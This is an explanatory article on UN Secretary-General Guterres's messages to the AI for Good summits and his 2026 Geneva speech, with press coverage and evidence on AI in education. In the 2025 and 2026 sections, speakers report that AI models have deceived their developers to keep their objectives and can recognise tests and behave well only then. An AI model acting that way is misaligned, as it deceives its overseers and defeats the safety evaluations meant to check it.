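# António Guterres's messages to the AI for Good Global Summits

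## What is the AI for Good summit, and how did Guterres first address it?

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017. He sent short messages to the AI for Good Global Summit, a Geneva conference on using artificial intelligence (AI) for development, in 2017, 2019, 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 he spoke in person in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in the same week and building as that year's summit. His ten years in office end on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Security Council had not yet chosen a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

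### The summit and its organisers

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the summit. Founded in 1865, ITU has 194 member states, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and sets technical standards. Its head, like Guterres, is called Secretary-General, so news reports on the summit often quote two people with the same title. Houlin Zhao held the ITU post at the time of the first summits, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin has held it since 2023.

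The first summit ran from 7 to 9 June 2017 at ITU's headquarters. ITU organised it with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American nonprofit that runs prize competitions for inventors, and with twenty UN agencies as partners. Just over 500 people attended, and the webcast received another 5,000 connections, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report*.

The organisers wanted to find uses of AI that would speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The 17 goals, which UN members set in 2015 with a deadline of 2030, cover poverty, hunger, health, education, climate and other areas. They have 169 targets and some 230 indicators, according to the programme page for ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* of 2018. At the 2017 summit, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described models that predict cholera outbreaks early enough to send vaccines and clean water in advance, and Andrew Zolli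 of the satellite company Planet Labs described monitoring crops in Kenya from orbit.

From 2018 the organisers put more weight on projects that could start within months. Teams spent a day working on satellite imagery, health, cities and trust in AI, then pitched their ideas to the whole meeting. The 2018 summit led to 35 projects, including a group on AI for health under ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO), according to ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019). Companies have played a large part as speakers, exhibitors and sponsors; Microsoft was the top sponsor in 2019. The Swiss government now co-convenes the event, and more than 50 UN bodies support it. Governments send ministers and officials, but not to negotiate treaties.

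Attendance has grown about twentyfold. The 2019 summit drew more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries. *AI造福人类全球峰会聚焦实际应用* (Wang and Ma, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the number of delegates at the 2026 summit above 10,000. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives a higher figure of over 12,000 people from 177 countries, which also counts attendees of the WSIS Forum, an older UN event on digital development held the same week.

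### What a Secretary-General's message can do

A message of this kind is a greeting that nobody votes on and that commits no government to anything. The 2017 text has about 210 words and the 2019 text about 250, so each takes a minute or two to read aloud. Guterres doesn't need to be present when the audience hears the message. The UN's file name for the video of *Secretary-General's video message to the “AI for good Global” summit* (2024) is dated 23 May, a week before the summit session on 30 May.

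The UN Secretary-General has little formal power over AI and cannot make law or regulate companies. Article 97 of the UN Charter makes him the organisation's "chief administrative officer", and under Article 98 he performs other functions entrusted to him by the General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN organs. He can also recommend actions to states, which *Secretariat of the UN*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, calls an "important responsibility".

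Guterres described these limits himself on 12 June 2023, at a press briefing that the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said he would look favourably on an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, which he valued for its expertise and limited regulatory functions. But he added that "only Member States can create it", and that only they could impose a legal ban on autonomous weapons.

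He also told the reporters what he could do alone. He was about to appoint a scientific advisory board, and he planned a high-level advisory body on AI for later in the year. He could also issue a voluntary code of conduct for digital platforms without the General Assembly's approval. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press reminded him that he and his predecessors had all called convening the UN's greatest power. A greeting to a conference is a mild use of that power, in which he can praise the attendees, warn them and ask them for things.

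### The video of 7 June 2017

Guterres had been in office for five months when the first summit opened. In *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit*, Guterres (2017) introduced himself as "someone with a background in engineering" and called AI a "remarkable phenomenon". He said it was already changing the world "socially, economically and politically", and spoke of "a new frontier", with advances "moving at warp speed".

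Guterres described the benefits in one sentence, saying that AI can analyse enormous volumes of data, which can improve predictions, prevent crimes and help governments serve people better. This is an odd list for a summit about the SDGs. He did not name the goals, and he left out health, education, hunger and the environment, the subjects on which the organisers had built the programme. Two of his three benefits, crime prevention and better public services, are mainly the responsibility of the state. He then named privacy and human rights among the concerns, but did not mention that using AI to prevent crime is one of the things that raises them.

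His other concerns were cybersecurity and the labour market, where he expected an "obvious and significant impact" but did not say whether it would be positive or negative. He spoke most about development. Poorer countries could gain from AI, he said, but they also faced "the highest risk of being left behind". Speakers at the summit shared this worry, and ITU's report on the event records a broad consensus that AI would widen the gaps between developed and developing countries and between the technology's owners and its users. Johnson (2018), as ITU's deputy head, gave the reasoning a year later in *Side event to the STI Forum*: AI needs vast amounts of data, which a country can get only through mass digitisation, and that requires affordable broadband, but half the world's population was still offline.

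Guterres asked for very little and proposed no rules or institutions. He did not mention weapons. He said the summit could help steer AI on a course "that benefits humanity" and offered the UN as "a universal platform for discussion". His last appeal, addressed to everyone, was to use AI "to enhance human dignity and serve the global good".

The views of the experts in Geneva may partly explain this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told the summit that researchers were "very, very far" from human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist sceptical of the field's progress, estimated that machines could do tasks that take a person about one second of thought. If Guterres listened to them, he had no obvious reason to warn that humans might lose control of machines.

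The video is often quoted alongside a second statement Guterres made the same day. In it he said AI could speed progress "towards a dignified life, in peace and prosperity, for all people", and that governments, industry and civil society should now consider how AI would affect the future. This statement comes from ITU's press release *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), not from the video. UN News' *UN artificial intelligence summit aims to tackle poverty, humanity's 'grand challenges'* quotes both, which makes them easy to confuse. The press release is more hopeful and mentions none of the specific dangers in the video.

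### Was there a message in 2018?

Three weeks after the second summit, Johnson gave a speech in New York that summarised Guterres's "opening address" to the summit, but a speechwriter most likely reused older text. The summary follows the 2017 video almost phrase by phrase, from the social, economic and political transformation to the better predictions and the prevention of crime. Johnson's media figures, with coverage reaching 100 million people and a Facebook segment with over 3 million views, also match those in ITU's report on 2017.

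Other records from May 2018 also suggest that Guterres did not address that year's summit. Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence For Good*, covered the opening for the news service Intellectual Property Watch and described the speakers one by one without mentioning him. The programme on ITU's website lists no item for him, and the opening-day press release, ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018), does not quote him. No 2018 message to the summit turned up in the UN's published statements either. The nearest equivalent is a video he recorded for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, which fell on 17 May, the summit's last day, and whose theme that year was the positive use of AI (ITU, 2018).

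At the second summit, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, spoke about the risk of abuse and called on governments to have "the appropriate guardrails in place", Saez reported. Guterres did not use the word "guardrails" in his first two messages, but he later adopted it to mean agreed limits on how people develop and use AI. He does not define guardrails as binding law.

### The message of 28 May 2019

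Guterres could not attend the third summit, according to UN News' *Artificial intelligence summit focuses on fighting hunger, climate crisis*, and sent a written message. Guterres (2019) opened *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit* by thanking ITU and its partners for exploring how technology could advance sustainable development, again without naming the SDGs themselves.

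The benefits he listed this time suited the audience better. He said AI could bring "improved access to health care" and faster economic development. UN teams were already using it "to tackle hunger, deliver medicine and connect schools", he said, and he asked for support for that work. He gave no figures and named no projects, so listeners could not judge from the message how much these teams had achieved.

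He warned that he could foresee "a world with diminished privacy, less human agency and accountability", in which income inequality widens and access to work narrows for millions. Privacy and jobs were also on his 2017 list, though he had not said then how he feared the job market would change. Agency and accountability were new. He defined neither term, but the plain sense is that people would make fewer decisions for themselves and that it would be harder to find anyone responsible for a decision. This is the closest the early messages come to the idea of human oversight, which requires that people can supervise an AI system's decisions, overrule them and answer for them. At the June 2023 briefing, Guterres said that the possible removal of human agency was, for him, "the central question" about AI.

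The 2019 text leaves out some of the 2017 concerns. It does not mention cybersecurity or developing countries, or use the phrase "human rights". Guterres had worried in 2017 about countries falling behind, but now he worried about workers and people on low incomes, wherever they lived. The text is only 250 words long, so the omissions may reflect a lack of space and are not good evidence of a change in policy. Zhao, opening the same summit, gave a longer list of concerns that included bias in algorithms and social manipulation, neither of which Guterres mentioned.

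The larger change was his request that governments, industry, academia and civil society together develop "the frameworks and systems that enable responsible innovation". These should be "nimble and adaptable" and produce both norms and self-regulation standards and "legally binding laws and instruments when needed". He did not explain this mixture in 2019, but he did at the 2023 briefing. He argued that where technology moves fast, norms written today will probably be out of date tomorrow, so regulation has to rely mostly on codes of conduct and other soft law that the parties keep revising. He reserved treaties for a few red lines, which he said only states can draw.

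In 2019 he named one such line, saying that machines with the power to select targets and take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. He introduced this with "As I have said before", so he was repeating an earlier appeal. It is the only demand in either early message that a lawyer could turn into a treaty article. For every other use of AI, the words "when needed" leave open who would decide that a law was needed and by what test. A government or company that preferred self-regulation could have agreed with the whole passage except the part about weapons.

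In 2019, Guterres claimed no larger role for the UN than he had in 2017. He described it as "well placed to be a forum for debate", having earlier called it a "universal platform for discussion", and he did not ask for a new body to study or supervise AI.

No message to the summit turned up in the UN's published statements for 2020, 2021 or 2022. This gap is less certain than the one in 2018, when the summit's programme and press coverage don't mention Guterres either. He kept sending messages for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day. In the 2021 message, *Secretary-General Urges Efforts to Ensure Digital Technologies Remain ‘Force for Good’*, he focused on the 3.7 billion people without an internet connection, most of them women. In 2022 he wrote about technology for older people and listed AI between 5G and the internet of things. His next known message to the summit, *Secretary-General's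 video message to the AI for Good Global Summit*, came on 6 July 2023, more than four years after the previous one.

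## What did Guterres tell the summits of 2023 and 2024?

### The video of 6 July 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven months before the 2023 summit, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, was constantly in the news. Guterres began by saying that the headlines "are not always positive". He said that even technology leaders and experts were warning of dangers, from autonomous lethal weapons to false information that undermines democracy. He added no judgement of his own about either danger. In 2019 he had told the summit that international law should prohibit such weapons, but in 2023 he made no request about them.

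He then turned to the benefits and mentioned the SDGs to the summit for the first time. He said AI could advance them by bringing "a massive leap in healthcare", eradicating diseases that affect millions, and transforming education. In 2019 he had spoken only of better access to health care. Eradication is a far bolder promise, since smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

In the middle of the message, Guterres said that governments, companies, UN agencies and academia share the responsibility for realising AI's potential and preventing harm. He said that AI had to benefit everyone, including the third of humanity still offline, and that human rights, transparency and accountability had to "light the way". He did not say who should be transparent to whom, or who would hold anyone to account.

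His main request was to "urgently find consensus around essential guardrails" for developing and deploying AI. In UN practice, consensus usually means that no state objects, which is hard to achieve on any subject. He did not say what the guardrails should be, who had to agree on them or whether they should be binding.

He asked less of the summit itself, only that it keep exploring practical uses of AI for the SDGs. He said these would complement the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group he planned to set up, and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members were preparing for the Summit of the Future in September 2024. In effect, the engineers and companies in Geneva would supply applications while others worked out the rules.

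### The video of 30 May 2024

Eleven months later, Guterres did not mention the worried experts. A repost by the UN's India office dates the message 31 May. He said that AI could "turbocharge sustainable development", a verb he had used about disinformation the year before. His examples were also more practical. AI could bring education and health care to remote areas, help farmers grow more, improve housing and transport design, and warn people of natural disasters. Speakers at the first summit had already described some of this work.

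He addressed the harms in one sentence, saying AI would have to reduce "bias, misinformation and security threats" rather than worsen them. He had not mentioned bias in his earlier summit messages. He treated all three as obstacles to development and did not say who might suffer from them.

He spent more time on four needs of developing countries. They needed help to harness AI for themselves, internet connections for people who had none, and more capacity in computing power, data and governance. The fourth need was incentives for AI developers and deployers to share the technology's benefits locally. He did not say what these incentives would be or who would pay for them, though this was the only item aimed at companies.

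He then passed on three recommendations from the Advisory Body, which he had launched later in 2023:

- an international scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities independently
- a structured dialogue to connect different governance efforts and harmonise standards across borders and sectors
- a large capacity-building effort, with funding to match

In May 2024, Guterres asked his listeners to "help build momentum" for the panel and the dialogue before the Summit of the Future, where he expected agreement on the Global Digital Compact. The UN has since set up the panel and held the dialogue.

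ITU also held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before the main session. It drew 70 ministers, regulators and other senior policymakers, according to a keynote by ITU's deputy head, *Tomas Lamanauskas* (2024). They discussed how to move "from principles to practice". Guterres therefore had more officials to address than in earlier years, and he now had proposals from his own experts to put to them.

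### What changed between the two messages

| | 6 July 2023 | 30 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A leap in health care, eradication of diseases, transformed education | Education and health care in remote areas, better harvests, sustainable housing and transport, disaster warnings |
| Dangers | Autonomous lethal weapons, disinformation that undermines democracy | Bias, misinformation, security threats |
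| Principles | Benefits for everyone, human rights, transparency, accountability | Safe, inclusive and accessible AI, no one left behind |
| Requests | Consensus on guardrails, more practical uses of AI for the SDGs | Help for developing countries, a scientific panel, a dialogue, funded capacity-building, support for the Global Digital Compact |

In his 2024 message, Guterres did not mention weapons, democracy, human rights, transparency or accountability, or use the word "guardrails". He used the word "governance" four times, though he had not used it in the 2023 message.

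The 2024 requests are much easier to act on. A government that fully agreed with Guterres in 2023 would still not have known what to do next, but in 2024 it could support a panel or pay for computing power. The newer requests are for a panel to study AI, a dialogue to discuss it and capacity-building to spread it. Unlike guardrails, these restrict nobody, so a company could welcome all three without changing a product.

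Guterres did not mention human oversight in either year, although he had warned the 2019 summit about "less human agency". The 2023 text mentions accountability, which is only part of human oversight. He also left out catastrophic risks and the possibility of humans losing control of AI.

### How the press reported them

Journalists often made the messages sound stronger or more specific than they were. UN News used the headline *UN chief says regulation needed for AI to ‘benefit everyone’*, but Guterres did not use the word "regulation" in the 2023 video. The article itself refers more accurately to guardrails and "guiding norms". The word may have come from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that she spoke that day about the "regulations and guardrails" the world needed. The UN's press office kept to Guterres's wording when it released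 the text as *Urging Creation of Guardrails, Secretary-General Tells AI for Good Summit*.

Guterres had told reporters three weeks earlier that he expected to rely mostly on codes of conduct and other soft law, but a reader of the UN News headline could easily think he was asking for legislation.

Hassan's *Antonio Guterres to set up AI advisory group* led with the planned Advisory Body, probably the most newsworthy item in the video. She also quoted Guterres as hoping that AI "charts the course that benefits humanity", which is not in the 2023 text but closely resembles a line from his 2017 video. In 2024, Euronews' *AI is 'changing our world and our lives,' UN chief says* described him as highlighting AI's "promises and perils". Only one sentence of his message covered harms. The reporters added the rest of the material on perils, including criticism of OpenAI's safety practices by executives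 who had recently left the company.

### Harsher words in June and July 2023

At his 12 June press briefing, Guterres said scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world had to take them seriously. He was apparently referring to a recent public statement in which prominent researchers and company heads called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The experts he cited in his Geneva message probably included the same people, but there he mentioned only their warnings about weapons and disinformation.

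He gave his strongest warning in June, when he told a reporter who had asked him a question that the world had to keep AI from developing in a way that abolishes human agency and "creates a monster that nobody will be able to control". When another reporter asked about a pause in AI development, he said the idea was interesting but would not solve the problem, because everything might go on as before afterward.

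But most of the briefing was about social media. Guterres said that future catastrophes should not distract people from the hate and lies already spreading online, and he blamed platforms for putting engagement ahead of privacy, truth and human rights. Fortune ran Lederer's Associated Press report under the headline *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies* (2023), which mixed up the two subjects. The monster in his answer was an uncontrollable AI, and the transcript does not contain the word "terrified".

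On 18 July, twelve days after the Geneva video, he spoke at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He added that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He himself described AI as a long-term global risk of the kind the UN Charter obliges its members to address together.

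He told the Council he wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control or oversight. He asked states to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons, and to develop rules for other military uses of AI. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the agencies for atomic energy and civil aviation and the UN's climate science panel as possible models.

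Guterres gave three reasons why governing AI would be difficult: powerful models were already available to the public, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits because copying a model leaves inspectors much less to find than building a uranium plant does, a point Guterres didn't pursue.

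Even this speech ended hopefully, with a call for a race to build AI that could "end poverty, banish hunger, cure cancer". These promises are larger than any he made at the Geneva summit. Press reports changed his vocabulary here too. AFP's *UN chief warns of AI risks to global peace* (2023) reported a call for "guardrails", a word that does not occur in the Council text.

### Why the summit heard a milder version

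Guterres gave the harsher warnings both 24 days before the 2023 video and 12 days after it, so a change of view cannot explain the video's milder tone. Length is a slightly better explanation, since the video has about 250 words and the Council speech has over a thousand. But the 2019 message was equally short, and in it he still called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The audience is a better explanation. Only states can agree on a treaty, as he had told the reporters in June, and the Council consists of states. The summit brings together engineers, companies and officials to promote useful applications, and the person who greets them is expected to be encouraging. He had demanded a ban before the same kind of audience in 2019, so leaving it out in 2023 was a choice. By July 2023 he was about to publish the demand, with a deadline, in a policy brief on peace and security, and may have seen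 less need to repeat it in a greeting. The format also mattered, because he had made the "monster" remark in answer to a reporter's question, and a video greeting takes no questions.

The occasion is also the more likely explanation for his tone in 2024, though the evidence is weaker. His tone had changed sharply within five weeks in the summer of 2023, when his opinions were presumably stable. But ten months separate the Council speech from the second video, long enough for his opinion to have softened, and he had already spoken more lightly when he launched the Advisory Body. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres recalled the "surreal experience" of watching an AI-made video of himself speaking flawless Chinese, a language he does not know.

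### The case against "AI for social good"

Guterres offered no evidence in either video that AI would advance the SDGs. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, criticized the idea on stage at the summit on 8 July 2025. She called "AI for social good" the new face of technosolutionism, which *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) defines as the belief that technological innovations can solve all complex social problems. In her abstract, published by Digital Watch, she argued that many such projects do not work as claimed, that they reproduce Eurocentrism and existing injustices, and that companies build them through extractive and "borderline illegal" practices.

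Her main example of failure was Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess welfare applications. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she says that the city "did everything right". The developers used only 15 criteria, left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, and invited outside scrutiny, but the city still had to halt the project. On the second charge, she cited an audit in which generative models read the same sentence in standard English and in a dialect. They associated the standard English version with intelligence and the dialect version with laziness and stupidity. On how companies build AI, she pointed to badly paid workers in poorer countries who label data and moderate disturbing content. She concluded that attacking complex political problems with such systems was like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

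The Amsterdam case is strong evidence that careful design may not be enough when a government uses AI to judge people. It is less relevant to flood warnings or crop advice, which do not score anyone. The dialect audit is harder to dismiss, because a tutoring program with the same bias could misjudge pupils in the remote areas that Guterres hoped to reach.

Defenders of such projects concede part of Birhane's argument. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* describes AI as one potential tool among others and argues that poor communities also need better policies and sustained investment in public institutions. Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that small models built for a specific purpose and managed with small communities might do some good. Guterres's 2024 wish for developing countries to harness AI "for themselves" is closer to this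 idea than his 2023 promise to eradicate diseases.

*Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper that proposes a method for auditing AI projects, finds that many are vague about the good they serve and often use the SDGs in place of a clear definition. This narrower criticism also applies to both videos, because Guterres named the goals but none of their 169 targets, and gave no way to tell whether AI had helped meet one.

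### The dispute over Birhane's slides

Two hours before the keynote, the organisers told Birhane that she had to change her slides or replace the speech with an informal conversation without visuals. She had sent them an abstract more than a month earlier and the slides a week earlier, according to her account, Birhane's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025). She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and took out a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to drop a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to withdraw but relented about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with that slide.

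Most of the details come from Birhane. According to Coda Story, ITU replied that speakers were free to give their own views on technology's place in society, but did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane said she had received no apology. She later gave the talk uncensored at MozFest, a festival run by the Mozilla Foundation, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. None of these accounts describes Guterres as involved in the dispute.

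Birhane argued that the episode showed whose interests the summit serves. She counted 82 speakers on its main stage, including 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. In the keynote she asked the UN to end its partnerships with companies whose contracts, she said, helped governments wage war. She also urged the organisers to stop measuring success by attendance, famous guests and the number of apps, and told Goudarzi that the proper measure was "actual improvement of lives on the ground".

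### Evidence from classrooms

By that standard, the best recent evidence concerns education, which Guterres named as a benefit in both videos. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes continued with ordinary lessons. In the others, teachers were to spend half of the weekly lessons using Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model, for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. The pupils then took a mathematics test without AI.

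The classes assigned to use Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) analysed 1,423 of the pupils and counted those in the Gemini classes even if they had hardly used the tool. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that pupils normally advance by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the figure partly reflects how slowly they usually learn.

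Google tested its own product, together with a partner called Fab AI. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. But the AEA RCT Registry, a public trial register run by American economists, lists the data as unavailable for public use, so outsiders cannot check it. The trial was also short and took place in 12 schools in one district.

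*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial in Britain that found no benefit. Franco and colleagues had 572 University of Nottingham students study Esperanto in a single supervised session. Some could use ChatGPT freely, some received advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. On a test without AI, neither ChatGPT group did measurably better than the web-only group, and the students with AI had attempted fewer practice questions. The Nottingham students worked alone for about 35 minutes, while teachers in Sierra Leone built an AI tool into lessons over two months. These differences may explain the results, though the trials also differed in age group, subject and product.

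The Sierra Leone result supports a more modest claim than the "transformation" of education that Guterres promised in 2023. It better fits his 2024 message, in which he described the benefits as dependent on connectivity, computing power and local capacity. The pupils needed computers and access to Gemini to benefit, and the third of humanity that he had described as offline could not have taken part.

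## What did he say in Geneva in 2025 and 2026?

### No message found for 2025

No message from Guterres to the 2025 summit, held from 8 to 11 July, was found in the event's records. *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings* (Mishra, 2025), a UN News report on the opening, quotes only Bogdan-Martin of ITU. The session list in Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) has no item for him. The governance day on 10 July was the most likely occasion for a greeting, because it brought ministers and senior officials together. But Digital Watch's transcript of that afternoon's keynote, in *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), contains no message from him, and ITU's closing press release (ITU, 2025) does not mention one.

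Guterres may still have sent a message. The session list gives titles but not speakers, so his message could have been part of the ten-minute "Welcome address" on the first morning, or a short video shown during another session. But UN News had reported his messages in 2017, 2019 and 2023, so Mishra would probably have mentioned a new one.

Guterres was still addressing conferences by video in June 2025, when he sent a message to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy held that year in Lillestrøm, Norway. In *Digital Cooperation ‘an Absolute Necessity, Shared Responsibility’, Says Secretary-General*, he told the forum that states were negotiating in New York over the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI that he had asked the 2024 summit to support. He also wanted to address "the concentration of digital power and decision-making in the hands of a few", which became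 one of his main warnings in Geneva a year later.

At the 2025 summit, Bogdan-Martin recalled that Guterres had visited ITU the year before and urged it to make sure that AI "doesn't stand for advancing inequality". In June 2024, he had said this to the ITU Council, a body of member states, in remarks that UN Geneva (2024) published. He also told the Council that AI was threatening privacy and human rights and that companies and others were deploying it "with few guardrails and little caution". His video to the 2024 summit, only weeks earlier, had mentioned neither human rights nor guardrails. His opinion can hardly have changed in that time, so the Council remarks are good evidence that he softened the video to suit its audience.

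### What Bogdan-Martin said in 2025

In her opening keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), Bogdan-Martin said that "the biggest risk we face isn't AI eliminating the human race". She was more worried about a race to put AI everywhere before people understood the consequences. She said people might mistake fluent text for meaning, grow dependent on machines or let them make important decisions. She also said that AI prototypes had deceived their developers in tests to preserve their own objectives, and called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes of building systems people can't fully control.

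She said the risk of leaving the most vulnerable further behind kept her up at night. About 2.6 billion people had never been online, and only 32 countries had AI data centres. In an ITU survey of its members, 85% of respondents had no AI policy or strategy, which Mishra's article misstated as 85% of countries. She also described a livestock app in West Africa that developers had trained on foreign breeds. It kept misdiagnosing the animals, and the farmers stopped using it.

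Two days later, on the governance day, she said that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance. She compared the UN's agreements to a compass, which "can't move a ship", and asked for inclusion, capacity and technical standards. The first two closely match what Guterres had asked for in 2024. ITU itself develops technical standards, and by then it had published over 150 related to AI.

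### The speech of 6 July 2026

Guterres gave his 2026 speech to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, not the summit. The United Nations' *GENEVA / GLOBAL DIALOGUE ON AI GOVERNANCE OPENING* (2026) lists footage of him arriving for the Dialogue at the Palexpo conference centre. The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July and the summit from 7 to 10 July, according to the sustainable development think tank IISD (2026). Guterres said that the summit "and its initiatives", later that week, would complement the Dialogue (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

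We found no separate message from Guterres to the 2026 summit. Neither ITU's press release for the formal opening on 8 July, *From principles to practice* (2026), nor its closing release mentions one.

Press reports did not clearly distinguish the two events. In the UN News article *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Johnson wrote that Guterres had addressed "the summit gathered in Geneva". Guterres said the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", but the article's timeline applies the phrase to both meetings. The article also puts private investment in AI infrastructure at $500 trillion, a thousand times the figure in the speech, and describes killer robots as "already the norm" on the battlefield, which Guterres did not say.

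The speech has more than 1,500 words, about six times as many as the 2023 video. He opened by saying that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that an experiment was being run on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He then gave three warnings, attributing them to science because the UN's new Scientific Panel was presenting its first report that morning.

Guterres first warned about speed. He said the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people, while AI took two. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies could use the phones and networks already built as the internet grew. His more important claim was that AI systems were now writing code, acting online and making choices "with less and less human oversight". The number of users isn't evidence for that claim, and he gave no other evidence.

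His second warning was about the power of a few companies and countries, which hold most of the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. He said this would become harder to change the longer governments waited. His third warning was that a lie made with AI can now persuade people as effectively as the truth, and that people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. He compared misplaced trust in machines to "vibe-coding", in which people let AI write software and accept it without looking closely.

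He then gave three examples of people who benefit: a mother whose cancer a rural clinic catches in time, a child with a tireless tutor, and a small farmer who gets the same forecasts as a large agribusiness. He said all of this was already happening but, as in 2019, he named no place or project. He also said AI "could compress decades of development into years", whereas penicillin took decades to reach the villages that most needed it.

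### Safety and the pledge on children

Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, the most advanced ones, and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the same meeting that this would be hard because tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, Johnson reported. A model could therefore meet a baseline by behaving well only during tests.

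Guterres did not say who should set the baselines or by when. He was more specific on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where he urged states to develop a framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

In Geneva he was most specific about children. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

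- companies must test it specifically for child safety, under independent oversight, before they deploy it
- companies must not let it generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images
- when a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support

Any child with a phone can use a general-purpose chatbot, so the first rule would cover most consumer AI unless companies could reliably keep children out. The third rule depends on the system detecting both that the user is a child and that the child is in distress. It also requires someone to respond in the child's language at any hour, and Guterres did not say who would pay for that.

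He argued that nobody lets a medicine reach a child before proving it safe, and that "we test every toy". The law requires these tests, but he asked AI companies for a pledge and named no penalty for breaking it. The second rule is also narrower than the problem that Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, described at the same meeting, because it covers images of children and would do little for adult victims. She said that a reported 99% of deepfakes are sexual and 96% target women and girls.

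The day after the speech, governments, UN agencies, technology companies and others launched at the Dialogue a coalition on children's rights and AI. It starts from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). The convention is a treaty, so unlike a pledge it is legally binding, but only on states and not on companies.

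### Money, data centres and weapons

Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had reached nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, while public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error". He gave no figure for the public investment. He also said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share knowledge and training, and that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

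He used "transparency" to mean environmental transparency. He said data centres already use more electricity than most countries and by 2030 could use more than all but five. Two weeks earlier he had asked every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land footprint and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. That request was far more practical than his 2023 message, which had mentioned transparency only as a principle. But he did not ask companies to disclose how their systems reach decisions or what happens when they fail. In Barbados he added a request for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

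The Dialogue dealt only with civilian AI, as Guterres acknowledged, but he used it to repeat his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He defined them as machines that select and engage a target and take a life "without human control and judgment". He called this "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", repeating the words he had used to the 2019 summit. In 2023 he had asked the Security Council for a treaty by 2026. Now, halfway through that year, he did not mention the deadline and said only that states were "already at the discussion table".

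InternetUA's *Гутерреш закликав розробити глобальні правила для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that the Dialogue's purpose was to discuss principles and that it would not prepare an international agreement.

### "Humans must decide"

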